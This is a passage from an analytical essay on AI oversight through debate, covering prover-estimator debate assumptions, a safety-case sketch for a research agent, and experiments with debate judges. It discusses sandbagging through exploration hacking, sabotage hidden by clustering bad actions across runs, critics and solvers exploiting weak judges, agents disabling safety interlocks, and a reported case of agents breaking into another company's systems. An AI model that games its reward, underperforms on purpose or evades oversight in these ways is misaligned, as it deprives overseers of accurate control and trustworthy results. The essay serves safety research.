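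The theorem's strict definition of independence required each piece of evidence to remain very likely to be right even if all the others were wrong. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post that nobody had independently checked, describes how this condition can fail. Suppose all the pieces share a blind spot that makes them wrong together once in a hundred cases. Each piece is still right 99 percent of the time, so checking them one by one reveals nothing unusual. But the majority vote is also wrong once in a hundred cases, however many pieces there are. Similarly, twenty performance tests of a program provide little more assurance than one if they all ran on the same faulty machine.

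The preprint acknowledges that asking people more questions of the same kind can't establish independence, because someone has to know where the evidence came from. It also notes that this affects safety. The protocol is sound for whatever question it is given, but the majority vote replaces the original question with a new one. If the pieces of evidence share an error, Alice can honestly report the result of the vote and still be wrong about the original question. Soundness therefore doesn't require stability, but using a majority vote to achieve stability makes safety depend on the evidence being independent.

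### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes, whose experiments had exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post about the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscation is a problem for schemes that split up questions. She called the title "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it. The 2026 version has the same title, but its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

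In a reply to another commenter, she called the stability condition pretty strong. As she understood the 2025 definition, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. Much honest reasoning has this form, including an engineer's step-by-step trace of a function to show that it returns the right value.

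The corrected definition resolves part of this objection. It allows such arguments, since every argument with q subclaims is at least q-stable. But an honest Alice who relies on a long chain of steps still does no better than blind search.

Barnes suggested that the key point was instead that the protocol didn't solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem. She had wanted debate to accept long arguments in which the debaters would know where to look for a flaw, such as the RSA example's proof that the number is composite. That proof isn't stable, because one false lemma would ruin it. Stability measures how well a conclusion survives errors in its parts, but Barnes was asking whether anyone could find those errors.

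She thought some arguments might be easier to stabilize than her experiments had suggested. The honest debaters in her physics debates might have done better by offering more independent lines of evidence. But extra evidence makes an argument longer, so she thought stability had to be weighed against length. The important measure is how quickly a debate reveals which side is dishonest. She cited Christiano's translation problem as a case where a model may know something without having a short, stable argument for it, though she acknowledged that such cases might be rare.

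Irving agreed with her assessment. He thought most experiments since hers had been too small or too limited to detect obfuscation, so he hoped for more debates between people and for datasets designed to reveal it. He and Brown-Cohen had already written in their post that the paper left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, suggested a way to find out. Two debaters see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so checking the steps would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

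Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument, and Irving replied by explaining why stability isn't enough without provability. Mathematicians can turn a long table of yes-or-no answers into a polynomial, a formula that also has values at points between the table's entries. If the range of possible values is large enough, changing a single answer changes the polynomial at almost every point. Checking its values at several random points would then give plenty of independent evidence about the whole table, and so a stable argument. But computing just one of those values generally requires the whole table. An honest Alice who can't compute the table can't answer the questions in her own argument, so the provability condition excludes that argument.

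### What Bob has to know

A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Suppose she planted the bug in part seven of the code change. Bob knows there is a bug somewhere and gives each part a 90 percent chance of being fine. Alice picks part seven, says "too high" and gains 0.9 every time. She gains by exposing the flaw in her own false argument, because the rules reward her for correcting Bob's estimates whether or not her original claim is true.

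Irving answered that the paper assumes Alice and Bob have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. Gurkenglas accepted that there were probably good reasons for the assumption but couldn't find it stated anywhere. Irving conceded that the authors had failed to say it explicitly, because they had taken it for granted for years. He was surprised that the word "heuristic" didn't appear in the final text.

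The assumption was already in the mathematics. The theorem lets Bob use any of Alice's strategies at every step of his own computation, so he can find out whatever she would say about part seven and adjust his estimate. A reader who understood the notation could have worked out the condition, but anyone planning to train two systems with this protocol would have needed it in plain words. It was stated that way only in response to a question about a possible counterexample. As Irving put it, any result of this kind needs a guarantee that "B knows what A knows."

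After the cylinder appeared, Lakatos's Alpha also said that everyone had understood the missing condition all along. Irving had better grounds for this claim because the theorem did contain the condition, but he still agreed that the authors should have stated it.

Unlike provability and stability, this condition protects soundness. If it fails, Alice can gain by being dishonest. Irving suggested meeting it by using similar models for both roles and letting Bob see either Alice's internal processing or the material she is working from. He expected the guarantee to fail if Alice were a stronger model than Bob or a very different one. Even two copies of the same model may not be enough. If Alice has spent hours writing a code change and Bob sees only the finished version, she may remember a shortcut she took that he has no reason to suspect.

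## Safety cases and experiments as tests of stated assumptions

The theorem about prover-estimator debate describes what happens when two systems play well and a person judges the last claim correctly. A company that wanted to use such a system would also have to show that training produces systems that play well, that people judge correctly, and that the system doesn't get worse after deployment. A safety case, which other safety-critical industries already use, lays out the whole argument that a system is safe in one particular use and the evidence for each part.

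*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for a system trained by debate. It splits the main claim into subclaims until each has some evidence under it, or a blank box where Buhl and colleagues had no evidence. Beside the evidence it lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would make the evidence insufficient. In Lakatos's terms, a defeater can be read as a suspected counterexample written next to the lemma it would refute.

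### A safety case for a research agent

The sketch is about an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers send a question to an offline data center, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours in place of one to two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. The questions exclude value judgments, and Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent is only slightly more capable than people. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked experimental data. Their argument has four claims:

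1. Training has brought the debaters close to best play, so that neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. Debaters close to best play give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent that is wrong so rarely cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an agent that is sincerely mistaken counts as dishonest.

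The claim that training reaches best play has little support. A proof could show that good enough debaters exist, and developers could see from flattening rewards that training had converged. But it might have converged at a point where no small change would help either debater, even though a large one would. As evidence that training can do better, the sketch cites a result that computers can quickly solve leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table of moves and payoffs. Debate in ordinary language is not such a game, and Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak.

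Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the argument for their accuracy relies on the very large evaluation that Irving described, in which people would judge every branch of every argument. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this evaluation, and the evaluation has to give true answers even if it changes slightly.

Obfuscated arguments could stop debate from matching the full evaluation. When the sketch appeared in May 2025, prover-estimator debate was unpublished, and Buhl and colleagues left a place in it for a proof that prover-estimator debate works. A developer who had filled that place with the theorem published the next month would have relied on a false result for about 13 months, until the correction.

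The full evaluation could also give false answers. A debater might use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another elsewhere, as in the argument about the iceberg. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Some truths about which research is promising may have no step-by-step argument. The judge in the sketch is a model that imitates people, so both the people and the imitation have to be accurate, and the model might misrepresent people's judgments on purpose. Buhl and colleagues don't know what level of systematic error in either would be low enough. They also left the evidence for stability blank.

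To keep the error rate from rising during use, the developers would hold debates about the agent's actions and go on retraining it. Let D be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between retrainings, and ε′ the error rate that remains at best play. The total loss over T decisions is then at most on the order of

D × k × √T + D × ε′ × T

Averaged over all decisions, the square-root term shrinks as T grows, but the other term stays at Dε′, so online training can't remove errors that debate fails to catch. If one decision can cost at most $5 and ε′ is 0.001, the constant term is half a cent per decision, however long training continues.

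The finished paper gets a more thorough check, in which a version of the model debates it n times and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 10 percent chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, it would pass three debates one time in a thousand. But a paper that exploits a fixed weakness in the judge would be as likely to pass all three debates as to pass one.

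The last claim depends on how many bad actions a run contains. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 of them is bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 50 bad actions. The average run then contains ten. Buhl and colleagues assume that each bad action is as harmful as one chosen by a skilled saboteur, and argue that there would still be too few. Their argument requires the runs to be isolated, so that bad actions can't build up from one run to the next. It also has to allow for clustering. An average of ten per run is compatible with 50 in every fifth run and none in the rest, and an agent could produce that pattern without any contact between runs by saving its bad actions for questions on one topic.

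UK AISI summarized the same argument in a post. Debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input would together solve outer alignment, which means rewarding the behavior developers want. If the stakes are low, adding online training would then be enough for inner alignment, which means that the system pursues what it was rewarded for.

| Condition | Failure it answers | Evidence available |
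|---|---|---|
| Exploration guarantees | A debater never tries a strategy that would earn more, so training never teaches it | Early ideas, but no reliable method |
| No obfuscated arguments | A debater wins with a flaw that neither side can find | The corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate, which may reject true answers that lack stable arguments |
| Good human input | Training rewards answers that exploit the judge's systematic errors | Trial debates with mixed results |
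| Online training | The system behaves differently in use than in training | Proofs of slowly growing loss, given accurate feedback |
| Low stakes | A few errors do serious harm before retraining corrects them | Analysis of what an agent could do in one particular setup |

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. They wrote it partly to find out which evidence is missing.

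### Why training has to try the best answer

Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only after the model has given it. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

Suppose a coding model can fix a bug with a quick patch worth 0.6 or a proper repair worth 1, and writes answers in groups of 16. If it attempts the proper repair once in 1,000 answers, about one group in 63 will contain an attempt, and training can start to reinforce it. If it attempts the repair once in a million answers, only about one group in 62,500 will contain one. Training might end before the model ever attempts the repair, and the model would then appear unable to do better than the patch.

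This can happen by chance or through exploration hacking, in which the model deliberately avoids the repair. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) formally define it as a model almost never producing the behavior developers want despite being capable of it. They trained models to underperform on certain tasks and found that these models could resist reinforcement learning meant to restore their performance, although monitors could detect them.

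In debate, the withheld answer might be an objection. Suppose Bob knows that a library function in Alice's code is unsafe but never mentions it. Training can't reward him for an objection he never makes, and Alice never learns to avoid the function. Both systems' rewards level off just as they would if the code had no such fault, so a developer who looks only at the reward curves can't distinguish this outcome from best play.

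The 2018 argument for debate includes the step that self-play brings the debaters close to best play. Its hidden lemma is that the debaters try the strategies that would improve their play. An exploration guarantee is evidence for this lemma, showing that a model is not passing up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues list several ways to look for such evidence, including these:

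- *Compare the model with a trusted one.* Developers take many answers from a model they trust and keep the best. If it scores 0.9 and the model in training has leveled off at 0.7, something is holding that model back. The comparison can't reveal a withheld answer that the trusted model would never find.
- *Keep training one debater.* Developers freeze Alice and go on training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she was not holding back. But if Bob is also withholding his best objections, further training may not bring them out.
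- *Predict what exploration would gain.* Another model learns to estimate how much reward is still available from strategies that the debaters haven't tried.
- *Examine the model's internals.* Researchers look for signs in its weights that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.

They strongly expect that developers will need new methods for looking inside models. They would rather try to detect whether a model is forgoing reward than whether it is scheming, because forgoing reward is relatively precise and scheming is hard to define.

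However, the answer is useful only if the reward is right. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, more exploration would lead the policy sooner to the overrated action that deletes a failing test. The exploration condition therefore depends on the human input condition, and a developer who met only the first could make the system worse.

### Training language models on the protocol

Guan and Hou tested whether ordinary training leads to good play in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Alice and Bob started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims in place of a person.

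In each training round, Guan and Hou updated Bob to reduce his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability for a subclaim and the judging models' assessment of its truth. Every fifth round, they updated Alice by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and his Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her KL divergence from the original model hardly changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave each a probability near 50 percent.

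Guan and Hou matched these results to assumptions of the theory:

| Assumption | What they measured | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator is well calibrated | Brier score in training | High variance and no consistent improvement |
| Decompositions are stable | Whether subclaims stay coherent with the claim above them | Subclaims drift away from that claim |
| Each side learns its best response | Alice's reward and KL divergence | Reward near zero or negative, and flat KL divergence |
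| The judging model is reliable | Agreement between repeated judgments | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

They conclude that the failures are structural, not just a result of using small models. They argue that the protocol's incentives may favor honesty without giving this kind of training a usable signal.

The table does not establish this. Stability limits how much errors about the subclaims can change the main conclusion, which is different from coherence. A proof with twelve necessary steps can be perfectly coherent and still have a ρ of 12. If a subclaim is unrelated to the claim above it, the model has not produced a decomposition, so there is no argument to measure for stability.

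The noisy rewards are a bigger difficulty, because a model will struggle to learn correct answers under any protocol if its rewards are only weakly related to correctness. Guan and Hou describe two comparison methods, one with a single model and one with ordinary debate, but their results compare the trained debaters only with untrained ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these models would have learned more without the protocol.

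Alice also had little chance to change, since an update every fifth round for up to 100 rounds gives at most 20 updates. With so few updates and a penalty for moving away from the original model, a flat KL divergence is not surprising.

Guan and Hou's stated limitations are also hard to reconcile with the claim about scale. They say that small models, limited computing power and shallow debates probably contributed to the lack of learning, and that the sample debate suggests a need for more advanced models. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days, and a model of that size is small for a task that requires breaking down arguments about long passages. They did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment does not show whether the protocol handles the problem it was designed for.

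Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, and they failed to find one. Their failure is a reason to ask for evidence that training reaches best play, since Buhl and colleagues had little evidence for this. But because so many assumptions failed together, the experiment can't show which one was responsible.

The proposed follow-up would do better because it tests the assumptions one at a time. Researchers would begin with claims that a program can check, which would make the rewards reliable. Then they would collect coherent decompositions and train Bob on them alone until his probabilities were accurate. They would train both systems together only after that, and test obfuscated arguments last.

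### Tests of the judge

Other recent experiments test whether debate gives a weaker judge better information. Most use a short exchange instead of a recursive debate, so they test the condition about human input, or an AI substitute for it, and provide little evidence about obfuscation or stability.

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the same Gemini model played Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A weaker model, the judge, decided whether her final answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. When they trained Alice without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

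| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between rewards from the judge alone and rewards from the correct answers. The slower decline is harder to interpret because Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so the same number of training steps changed Alice less. Slower training might delay the exploitation of a judge even if the critic had no effect, but it would less easily explain the higher peak.

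Debate also let Bob exploit the judge. In early trials, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every time because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, which also kept him from fully explaining complicated errors. They think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. A word limit deals with one known bias, so it is closer to exception-barring than to repairing the assumption that the judge responds to good arguments.

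Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less favorable outcome. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the starting model, so it had little left to learn about solving or criticizing them.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. Without training any models, they compared debate with a format in which one model defends its own solution unopposed. Judges assessed stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate improved their verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

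In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions less often after reading a critique, and tended to summarize its objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues therefore propose two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at recognizing errors, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

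This resembles lemma-incorporation, since the conditions come from studying how debate failed, and a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. But the two conditions failed together, so we can't tell from the experiment whether debate would still help if only one held. Elasky and colleagues treat the conditions as a hypothesis because they drew them from the same five pairings that the conditions explain. They also say they tested only a narrow prerequisite of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, namely whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions whose answers a program can check.

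In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. It did not improve when a single model argued for one of the statements, even though participants could question the model.

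These results support debate over one-sided advice, but an accuracy of 57.6 percent is only 7.6 points above guessing between two statements, and far below the 90 percent that Barnes and colleagues wanted in their physics debates. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

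Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, although that fall could be due to chance. The safety case uses a model in place of the human judges, and evidence that debate helps people does not show that it helps this model, so developers would have to test it separately. A model trained to imitate people might also respond differently from the general-purpose models in this experiment.

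### Safety cases before training runs

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers a system that has finished its main training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after development. In established safety engineering, a safety case helps people find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On this view, a developer should use the safety case while the design can still change.

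In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that such cases could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

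The proposal followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use. One guideline keeps a model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders, the condition that came out of the experiment with penalized reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November.

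The guidelines also provide for challenges to the argument. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a "dissent report", in which someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to reply, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run. To know which runs are affected, the company needs a record of what each safety case assumed. That record has to name the components each case depends on, because nobody can tell from a general claim that the sandbox is secure whether a flaw in one network component matters.

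## When adding an assumption is progress

Listing the assumptions in a safety case helps only if they are worth making. Anyone can make a false claim true by adding a condition, but the condition may contribute nothing. In Lakatos's dialogue, the teacher twice repairs his lemma about removing triangles. A pupil called Kappa then "generously" agrees that V − E + F does not change if the class removes the triangles in a way that does not change it. Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as something that satisfies Euler's formula, but according to a footnote, the mathematician R. Baltzer proposed much the same definition in 1860.

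The equivalent for debate would be "Debate produces true answers whenever the side with the true answer wins," which is unobjectionable but useless to developers.

### Five tests for an added condition

The following tests are a proposal based on how reward modeling, amplification and debate failed and were repaired. The designers of those methods did not propose the tests themselves.

1. The condition comes from the step that failed.
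2. It is weaker than "the scheme works".
3. Developers can check it before or during training.
4. If it fails, the scheme becomes less useful but no less safe.
5. Developers can recognize the cases that violate it, or keep them out.

A condition that comes from the failed step covers cases nobody has met yet. Currie explains in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (1979) that finding the lemma a counterexample violates shows that the counterexample belongs to a class of objects that all lack something the theorem needs. A developer who only lists known failures learns nothing about the rest of the class.

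The second test excludes Kappa's lemma. In practice, it means developers should be able to tell whether a condition holds without first finding out whether the scheme gave the right answer. The first repair of debate did poorly on this test because it assumed that an honest debater can find the flaw in any false argument, which is most of what debate was supposed to achieve. Stability does better, because if a conclusion needs a majority of twelve studies and has eight in its favor, anyone can work out that ρ is 4 without holding a debate.

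In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) considers it unusually easy to confirm that models can do a certain task, because if 2021 models could do it, later ones probably can too. But a claim that a model can't do something, such as escape from its test environment, may be false of the next model, so developers have to check it again for each new one.

Developers also need to check the condition itself, because the result can be correct even when the condition is violated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. Its V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, as Euler's formula requires, because the hole lowers the total by 2 and the two ring-shaped faces around its ends raise it by 1 each. Similarly, if reviewers approve too many faulty code changes and an automatic test wrongly rejects about as many good ones, the overall approval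 rate will look right even though both checks are unreliable.

The fourth test is what kind of mistake results if the condition fails. If a true answer loses a debate, the company can't use it, but a false answer that wins may do harm before the company notices. Since developers can rarely be certain that a condition holds, they should prefer one whose failure leads only to the loss of true answers. But a scheme that rejects too much good work may eventually reduce safety too, by driving a company to a less careful scheme.

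The fifth test is stricter than the third. Suppose developers examine a random sample of code changes and estimate that reviewers see all the effects of 98 percent of them. They have checked the condition, but about 200 of the next 10,000 changes will violate it, and they don't know which. To pass the fifth test, they need a way to pick out those 200 changes or stop them from going ahead.

Passing one of the last two tests can make up for failing the other, so a condition is most worrying when it fails both. Developers don't need to recognize harmless violations, and a dangerous violation matters less if they can prevent it.

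### The tests applied to five conditions

| Condition | Comes from the failed step | Weaker than "it works" | Checkable | Failure costs only usefulness | Violations recognizable or avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the policy stays close to the reward model's data | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, with a cap |
| Full observability: evaluators see everything that matters | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | Rarely |
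| Decomposability: easier subquestions settle the question | Yes | Barely | Where people know the answers | Not reliably | Sometimes |
| Stability: small errors about subclaims stay small | Yes, since the correction | Yes | Not yet for realistic arguments | Yes | Not needed for safety |
| Low stakes: a few bad decisions do no irreversible harm | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly, with limited permissions |

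The coverage assumption does well because developers can enforce it. Best-of-n sampling can select a response only if it appears among the n candidates, so its chance of being selected is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single sample. If the reward model's training data came from the same original model, a developer who uses best-of-16 knows that C is at most 16 without measuring it. Reinforcement learning provides no such automatic limit, but developers can choose to enforce one at the expense of making the policy less useful.

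The low-stakes assumption is similar. A violation can be disastrous, but developers can withhold the permissions that would make a violation possible. It is harder to prevent a gradual loss of control this way, because each decision involved really is low-stakes.

By contrast, nobody yet knows how to confirm that realistic arguments are stable, but the main harm of an unstable argument is that the honest debater fails to win. That is no longer true if designers replace the original question with a majority vote to make the argument stable, because safety then depends on the evidence being independent.

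Decomposability barely passes the second test. The version that survives the counterexamples requires errors to stay small when the overseer combines the answers, which is a large part of what it means for amplification to work. The overseer will also notice only some of its failures. If she can't think of any subquestions, she will know that she is stuck, but if she combines hundreds of slightly biased estimates, she may confidently reach a wrong answer.

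Full observability is the weakest of the five conditions, because evaluators can't list the things they fail to see. Developers can plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch, but this tests only for faults that people can invent. If the condition fails, training rewards the system for exploiting what evaluators miss.

### Saving a claim with too many conditions

One could object that any claim will survive if its defenders keep adding conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about restricting Euler's theorem. Each restriction leaves the theorem with less content, and at the limit it becomes the tautology that all solids satisfying the formula satisfy the formula.

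The second test rules out a single empty condition, but several reasonable conditions can still exclude most of the intended work when combined. If a scheme needs ten independent conditions and each holds for 80 percent of a company's tasks, all ten hold for only about 11 percent. Developers should therefore report how much of the intended work meets every condition.

Lakatos's later work on science suggests another safeguard. He described a research programme as a series of theories that share the same core ideas. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core ideas and change the auxiliary assumptions around them. He called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the event. For example, the astronomer Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades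 in advance.

The same distinction can apply to oversight, though Lakatos did not write about that subject. The coverage condition implied that labels on rare responses that training might make common would be more useful than labels on typical ones, and experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues confirmed this. By contrast, the 150-word limit on critiques stopped a debater from winning with long ones but did not help predict the judge's next weakness.

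Lakatos thought scientists should not abandon a theory at its first failure. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and he thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein's replaced it. Researchers can likewise keep working on debate despite counterexamples they can't yet answer. A company that already relies on debate to supervise an agent has less freedom to do this, because the agent could cause harm before the counterexamples are answered.

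A commenter on Christiano's post had the opposite complaint, that alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions. The commenter suggested that researchers picked up this reluctance from machine learning, where people usually assume nothing about the function they want a model to learn.

The commenter's example was an agent with built-in safety interlocks. The agent might disable them if its model of the world wrongly predicted that some sequence of actions would leave them intact and produce excellent results. The commenter proposed assuming that this error is very unlikely and supporting the assumption with simulations and real-life experiments. This assumption concerns a definite step, and developers can at least partly check it. But it fails the fourth test, because if it is false, the agent loses its safeguards.

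### A list that may never end

Alpha's complaint that the theorem would keep getting longer also applies to oversight. Debate now needs provable and stable arguments, a judge who is right about the last claim, and an estimator with the prover's knowledge, and nobody can promise that this list is complete.

Another comment on Christiano's post compares his method to a technique that computer scientists use to find, for instance, a program that works on every input. The search starts with a candidate program and looks for an input that breaks it. It adds that input to a list, finds a new program that handles everything on the list, and repeats until no input can break the latest program. Christiano's method has no such clear end, because failing to think of another story doesn't prove that none exists.

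Wei Dai asked Christiano why the history of cryptography, where proofs of security have often left gaps, did not make him much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano replied that for almost any practical system with a supposed proof of security, a layperson with some theoretical background could quickly describe attacks that the proof did not rule out. He guessed that somebody already knew of a material weakness in the security proof for SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. In his experience, theorists could easily describe such gaps, which remained mainly because people gave security a low priority. He was also less convinced than Wei Dai that alignment resembles security.

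An endless list of assumptions is less of a problem if outsiders can easily find the next one and developers act on it. This is more reassuring for gaps in a published proof than for facts that evaluators can't see, since outsiders may not see those facts either.

Christiano also described how he would test a scheme before using it where failure would be catastrophic. He would check its key claims separately and make the training as bad as the safety argument's conditions allow. For example, if the argument allows one wrong label in 20, developers could mislabel that many examples, choosing the ones where errors would do the most damage. If the system then misbehaves even though every stated condition holds, the argument has a hidden lemma, as Cauchy's did when the cylinder met all its conditions.

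### Restricting a theorem and restricting a technology

The teacher could exclude picture frames from Euler's theorem without anyone having to stop making them. A developer who restricts a safety claim to low-stakes uses also changes only the claim, but somebody still has to stop the company from letting the same model make $50 million transfers. Such high-stakes uses may be the most profitable.

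Tasks outside the conditions can account for most of the risk. Suppose a company gives a system 10,000 tasks, 5 percent of them fall outside the conditions, and 1 percent of the results in each group are faulty. That makes about 95 faults inside the conditions and 5 outside. If the oversight scheme catches 99.9 percent of the faults inside the conditions but only half of those outside, it misses about 0.1 of the first group and 2.5 of the second. About 96 percent of the missed faults then come from 5 percent of the tasks, and a better proof about the other 95 percent would hardly reduce the total.

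Currie raises a related difficulty in mathematics. Once a theorem covers only solids without tunnels, a picture frame satisfies it trivially, because the theorem no longer makes any claim about picture frames. He asks whether mathematicians should be content with this or look for a relationship that holds for every polyhedron. One way to find it is to introduce a quantity that is zero in the original cases. If g is the number of tunnels, then for a solid with a single surface and simply connected faces,

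V − E + F = 2 − 2g

With no tunnels this is Euler's formula, and with one it gives the picture frame's total of 0.

A condition on a technology is also more useful if it comes with a quantity like g. The bound 2Cε still applies when a policy moves further from the data, and a developer can use it to see how much worse the guaranteed loss becomes. In debate, ρ does the same for the honest debater's advantage. Quantifying how much an evaluator fails to see is much harder.

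### Which counterexamples are plausible

All five tests apply only after someone has accepted a counterexample, and whether a failure story is plausible is partly a matter of judgment.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is good enough reason to change an algorithm. Shah recalled that people had raised the translation problem as an objection to amplification by about 2016, and asked why Christiano had started on a different algorithm only years later. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", and that there had probably always been failure stories for amplification. He had spent part of the intervening time on applied work, and he had needed many examples to get clear about what safety required, so he recognized the importance of the translation problem only later.

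In a draft summary for the newsletter, Shah pointed out that one story seems to defeat every algorithm. Developers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that fails in it, and then the circumstance arises. Christiano accepted this as a starting point. He would then ask what the model had learned, why training would favor it over the alternatives, and why it would end up killing people. He adds details until the story contradicts itself or he is convinced that somebody could supply the rest, since nobody could specify every parameter of a large model. Shah replied that he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions yet, though he meant this as a comment on himself, not on the method.

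That is a serious limitation for a safety case, because people other than its author have to be able to check it. A partial remedy is to ask which step of the argument a story would break. Shah's general story does not identify a step, so it fits every algorithm and nobody can use it to repair a particular step.

A commenter, Ofer, offered a story that is nearly as general but does identify a step. It applies to any competitive scheme in which AI helpers make other models safe or check them. If no model is both capable enough to help and simple enough for people to trust without another helper, developers will eventually train a dangerous helper with nothing to check it. Ofer compared this to evolution, which produced early mammals that were simple but useless for such work, and humans, who might be useful but aren't simple. The story exposes the assumption that at least one model meets both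 requirements, and developers can look for such a model before they rely on the scheme.

Another commenter worried that a loose standard would count anything logically and physically possible as plausible. Christiano saw no need for a firm line, as long as the most plausible remaining failure becomes less plausible over time. A company can't wait indefinitely, so it has to decide in advance how implausible the remaining failures must be before it uses the system.

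### Criticism of Lakatos's account

Currie found a similar problem in Lakatos. Mathematicians can stretch the word "polyhedron" to cover stranger and stranger objects, and with enough stretching they would have to count the faces and edges of a continuous function. Currie saw no general rule for deciding when this stops being interesting and becomes merely annoying. The best answer he could suggest was that interesting stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, but this did not satisfy him. His criticism applies more strongly to AI, because "honest" and "harmful" are much vaguer than "polyhedron".

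Other critics have questioned whether Lakatos's history is accurate. He claimed that mathematicians did not use his method before the 1840s, and Currie notes that the book never explains how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed without it. Lakatos wrote that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions." Most of this criticism doesn't apply to AI oversight, since a developer can use lemma-incorporation whether or not Cauchy's successors did. But Currie also thought Lakatos should have relied less on history and defended his rules more on their merits, and the five tests need to be defended on their merits too.

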